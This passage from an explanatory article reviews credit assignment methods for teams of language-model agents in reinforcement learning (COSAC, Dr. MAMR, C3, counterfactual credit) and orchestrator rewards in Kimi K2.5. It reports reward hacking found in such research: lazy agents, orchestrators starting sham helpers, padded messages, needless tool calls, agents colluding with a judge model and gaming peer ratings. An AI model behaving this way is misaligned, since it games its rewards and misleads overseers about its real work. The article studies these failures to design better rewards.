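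If three of four agents are right, individual correctness and correct consensus are both 0.75. If one is right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, individual correctness is 0.25 and correct consensus is 0. The consensus score therefore gives agents no reason to join a wrong majority, but it also gives a lone correct agent no credit.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared two ways of learning from this reward. MA-GRPO gives all four agents the same advantage. Their method, COSAC, uses regression to estimate how much each agent's choice of answer adds to the team's reward. It then samples later agents' responses to different choices, which takes more computation but no further grading.

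In one run, the first and last agents answered correctly and the middle two did not. MA-GRPO gave all four an advantage of −0.016, while COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138.

The table shows the average team reward over the whole of training and the reward at the end, across ten questions.

| Weight on individual correctness | MA-GRPO, average | COSAC, average | MA-GRPO, final | COSAC, final |
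|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| 0.5 | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| 1 | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

Only scores within the same row can be compared fairly. Individual correctness is never lower than correct consensus and is higher when the majority is wrong, so the same answers can score more in the lower rows. Higher scores further down a column therefore don't show that individual reward works better. COSAC learned faster at every weight, with the smallest lead at a weight of 1. Most of the differences in final reward are within the margin of error.

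The sweep also doesn't vary τ, because both scores are team scores and all four agents receive the same mixture at every weight. Varying it would require rewarding each agent partly for its own answer. At τ = 0, the first agent would gain nothing by explaining its reasoning clearly to the others, and raising τ would give it a reason to do so. This experiment would be easy to run with the same questions.

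COSAC also did better than MA-GRPO on a coding task with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer. However, one of the ten programming problems accounted for 81% of the gain.

### Lazy agents that take turns

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (November 2025) studies lazy agents in a system called ReMA. One agent plans and monitors the work, and a second does the reasoning. They take turns, and every turn receives the same training signal, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often left its message blank or repeated what the planner had written.

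To measure laziness, the researchers hid one message from the model's attention and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change meant the hidden message had contributed little. Before training, both agents had substantial influence by this measure. During ReMA's training, the planner's influence grew, while the reasoning agent's fell almost to zero.

Training also lowered the team's score on MATH500, a set of math problems, from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

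The paper attributes part of the problem to the formula that turns rewards into updates. ReMA divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, T, so that long conversations don't dominate training. Each message gets half of the update in a successful two-turn conversation but only a sixth in a six-turn one, so an opening message that leads to a quick success is reinforced three times as strongly as one that leads to a slow success. Early in training, the conversations with a lazy agent were the shorter ones.

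This explanation is incomplete. According to the paper, short conversations are also penalized less when they fail, but the same formula penalizes them more. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the stronger rewards and stronger penalties cancel out on average. The division would favor laziness if short conversations also succeeded more often, for example because an unskilled partner adds mistakes. The formula would then amplify something like the original lazy-agent problem.

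Either way, the reasoning agent is lazy and not a free rider, because neither agent pays a private cost for writing.

The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

1. It removes the division by T.
2. It adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one. To make the estimate less dependent on wording, it averages over messages with similar meanings from different runs.
3. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards this if ignoring the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

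The paper calls the second change "Shapley-inspired" because it averages a message's effect over several contexts, as the Shapley value averages over groups. But it measures a message's influence on the next message, while a Shapley value would measure its effect on the team's reward. A confident mistake can be very influential, and the bonus does not count against it, although the reward for the final answer still does.

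The remedy worked well on mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One model, GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

A team trained on the shared signal did worse than a single model, but did better once both agents contributed. ReMA's training reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's stayed stable.

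All three changes seem to improve accuracy. On OlympiadBench, the full method scored 52.3% with the smaller model. Restoring the division by T lowered the score to 47.9%, removing the influence bonus to 45.3%, and removing restarts to 50.6%. The division by T clearly hurts accuracy, even if the paper's explanation is doubtful.

### Crediting a message by rerunning the conversation

Designers use an influence score as a substitute for knowing how the run would have ended if the agent had written something else. COMA estimates that outcome with a critic, but a conversation is much easier to replay than a StarCraft battle.

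In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose C3, a method for assigning credit to individual messages. It goes back to one point in a recorded run, has the agent write several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team continue from each one to the end. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

Suppose a planner writes two plans and a solver tries each four times. The first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one. Their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first gets a credit of +0.5 and the second −0.5. This takes ten messages (two plans and eight solutions), while eight separate runs would take sixteen.

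Chen and colleagues tested how well C3 ranks alternative messages in a team of two. As a reference, they continued each alternative 16 more times. C3's ranking, based on four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it still scored below C3 when given up to four times as much data. Two independent references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best score this test allows.

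The critic's task was harder because it had to evaluate new messages without their continuations. But because it doesn't need continuations, using it takes almost no compute once it is trained.

Teams trained with C3's credit also scored higher. With a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per message, they reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for teams trained with a shared advantage and 69.3% for teams trained with a critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the untrained model by an average of 2.3 points over four benchmarks, and the critic by 1.2. Some of the large gain under the tighter limit may therefore have come from learning to write shorter solutions.

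#### When a rerun is exact

A rerun gives unbiased credit only if restoring the record restores everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the record contains everything the later agents use, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next, the rerun starts from the same situation.
- If something is truly random, such as a search tool that returns varying results, the program can draw it again. The credit stays unbiased but becomes noisier.
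- If something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, such as a change on an outside website, the method offers no guarantee.

Even then, "exact" means only that the error comes from sampling and shrinks with more continuations.

Zhang proves that hidden information can conceal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent always picks the tool that suits a hidden setting, and always succeeds. In one possible world, the first tool works in both settings and the second works in only one. In another, the roles are reversed. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs can determine which tool is better.

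#### Long chains of agents

C3's noise depends on how many continuations each message gets and how much their results vary, with no separate term for the number of agents. A different problem in long chains is that the continuations rank opening messages less consistently. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents in the chain, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten.

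The main reason is that the opening message matters less in a long chain. In the chain of ten, the first agent only reads the problem, and its alternative messages lead to almost the same average result. Based on the variances Chen and colleagues report, matching the two-agent chain would take roughly a hundred continuations of each alternative in each half, instead of two. That would rarely be worth the extra computation, since even the best opening message would barely improve the result.

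C3 also uses many reward evaluations. When Deshmukh and colleagues limited all methods to about the same number, C3 could start only two runs per update instead of eight. Its average reward on the science questions was between 0.56 and 0.63, below MA-GRPO's at every weight. C3 therefore suits tasks where grading an answer takes few resources and generating text takes most of them.

### Removing an agent from the conversation

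Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use a comparison that takes less computation. Each team has a Thinker, which writes its reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's basic credit is the team's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. This is a difference reward with the agent's absence as the default.

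If the Solver would have been right without the Thinker's message, the Thinker gets no reward for a correct answer, whatever it wrote. A shared reward would have reinforced the message. The same comparison is impossible for the Solver, because without it there is no answer to grade. The Solver therefore learns from a combination of the team's result and the result it gets working alone.

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent changes what the others read, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence. In their analysis, this shifts the credit for every alternative message at a given point by the same amount. The shift doesn't change which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

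Compared with a shared reward, the method raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for each of four models trained with GRPO. On AMC23, a small set of contest problems, it raised one model's accuracy from 25% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%.

#### Agents that rate each other

Li and colleagues also tried a reward that blends the team's result with each agent's ratings of its own contribution and its partner's. Both agents receive +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The ratings determine each agent's share of the credit or blame, which can change its reward by at most 0.2.

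If training also shapes the ratings, an agent can use them to bet on whether the answer will be right. An agent that expects the answer to be right more than half the time gains by rating itself high and its partner low. If it expects a wrong answer, it gains by doing the opposite. The limit of 0.2 keeps this gain from outweighing the reward for a correct answer. The method showed no consistent advantage over a shared reward.

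The ratings are unusual because they make the agents compete with each other. In most of these teams, a correct answer benefits every member, so the results provide little evidence about whether a language model trained only on its own payoff would defect in a social dilemma. The experiments with secret tools don't settle this either, because they involved no training.

### Paying an orchestrator for parallel work

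In larger systems, one model acts as an orchestrator that divides a task, starts helper agents and combines their results. Rewarding only the final answer may never teach it to delegate, because its first attempts at delegating are likely to make the answer worse. Designers therefore add rewards for how the team works, but agents can learn to collect these without doing anything useful.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the survey from May 2026, lists five such failures:

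| Failure | What the agents do | What makes it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sham parallel work | The orchestrator starts helpers that do nothing useful | A bonus for working in parallel |
| Free riding or laziness | An agent contributes little | Equal credit for the team's result |
| Padded messages | Agents write longer messages | Partial credit from a judge for each message |
| Needless tool use | Agents repeat calls to tools | A reward for each successful call |
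| Collusion with the judge | The agents and a similar model that judges them drift together | A judge without an independent standard |

In four of the five cases, the agents are collecting some reward other than the team's true result, so giving that result more weight would reduce the incentive. The exception is free riding or laziness, where the team's result is already the reward.

The survey's main worked case is Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its orchestrator's reward has three terms:

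r = r_perf + λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish

The first term is the result of the task. The second rewards finishing faster than a single agent would, and the third rewards having all the helpers finish. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the result counts by the end.

To see what each reward term is for, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each bonus is worth 0.3. For now, the parallel bonus is naive and applies whenever helpers run at the same time.

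| What the orchestrator does | Chance of success | Result only | With parallel bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Starts helpers and abandons them | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gives helpers trivial tasks | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Divides the task clumsily | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Divides the task well | 70% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

When the reward depends only on the result, an inexperienced model scores higher by working alone, so it never gets the practice it needs to divide tasks well. Adding the parallel bonus makes clumsy division score higher than working alone, but abandoning helpers scores higher still. The finish bonus corrects this but leaves one loophole: the model can give its helpers trivial tasks. A parallel bonus given only for a real gain in speed, as Kimi's is meant to be, would lower the reward for trivial tasks to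 0.9 and close the loophole.

Once both bonuses reach zero, the orchestrator receives only the rewards in the "result only" column, but dividing the task well is now the highest-reward behavior it has learned. OpenAI Five changed τ during training for a similar reason.

The final reward still doesn't penalize waste. In the example, an orchestrator that works alone and one that starts useless helpers both get 0.6. If an orchestrator learned to start useless helpers while the bonuses were high, none of these three terms would remove the habit later. A small penalty for the computation each helper uses would discourage it.

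Moonshot has not published the exact schedule or enough detail to reproduce the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much each term contributes. Designers set the weights by hand in every mixed reward the survey reviewed.

Rerunning a task to measure how much one decision contributed would take a lot of computation in a system this large. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 helpers over 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 helpers over 4,000 steps. To test a different way of dividing the task at the start, C3 would have to repeat nearly all of that work several times, and the comparison would be unreliable if any step had changed something outside the record.
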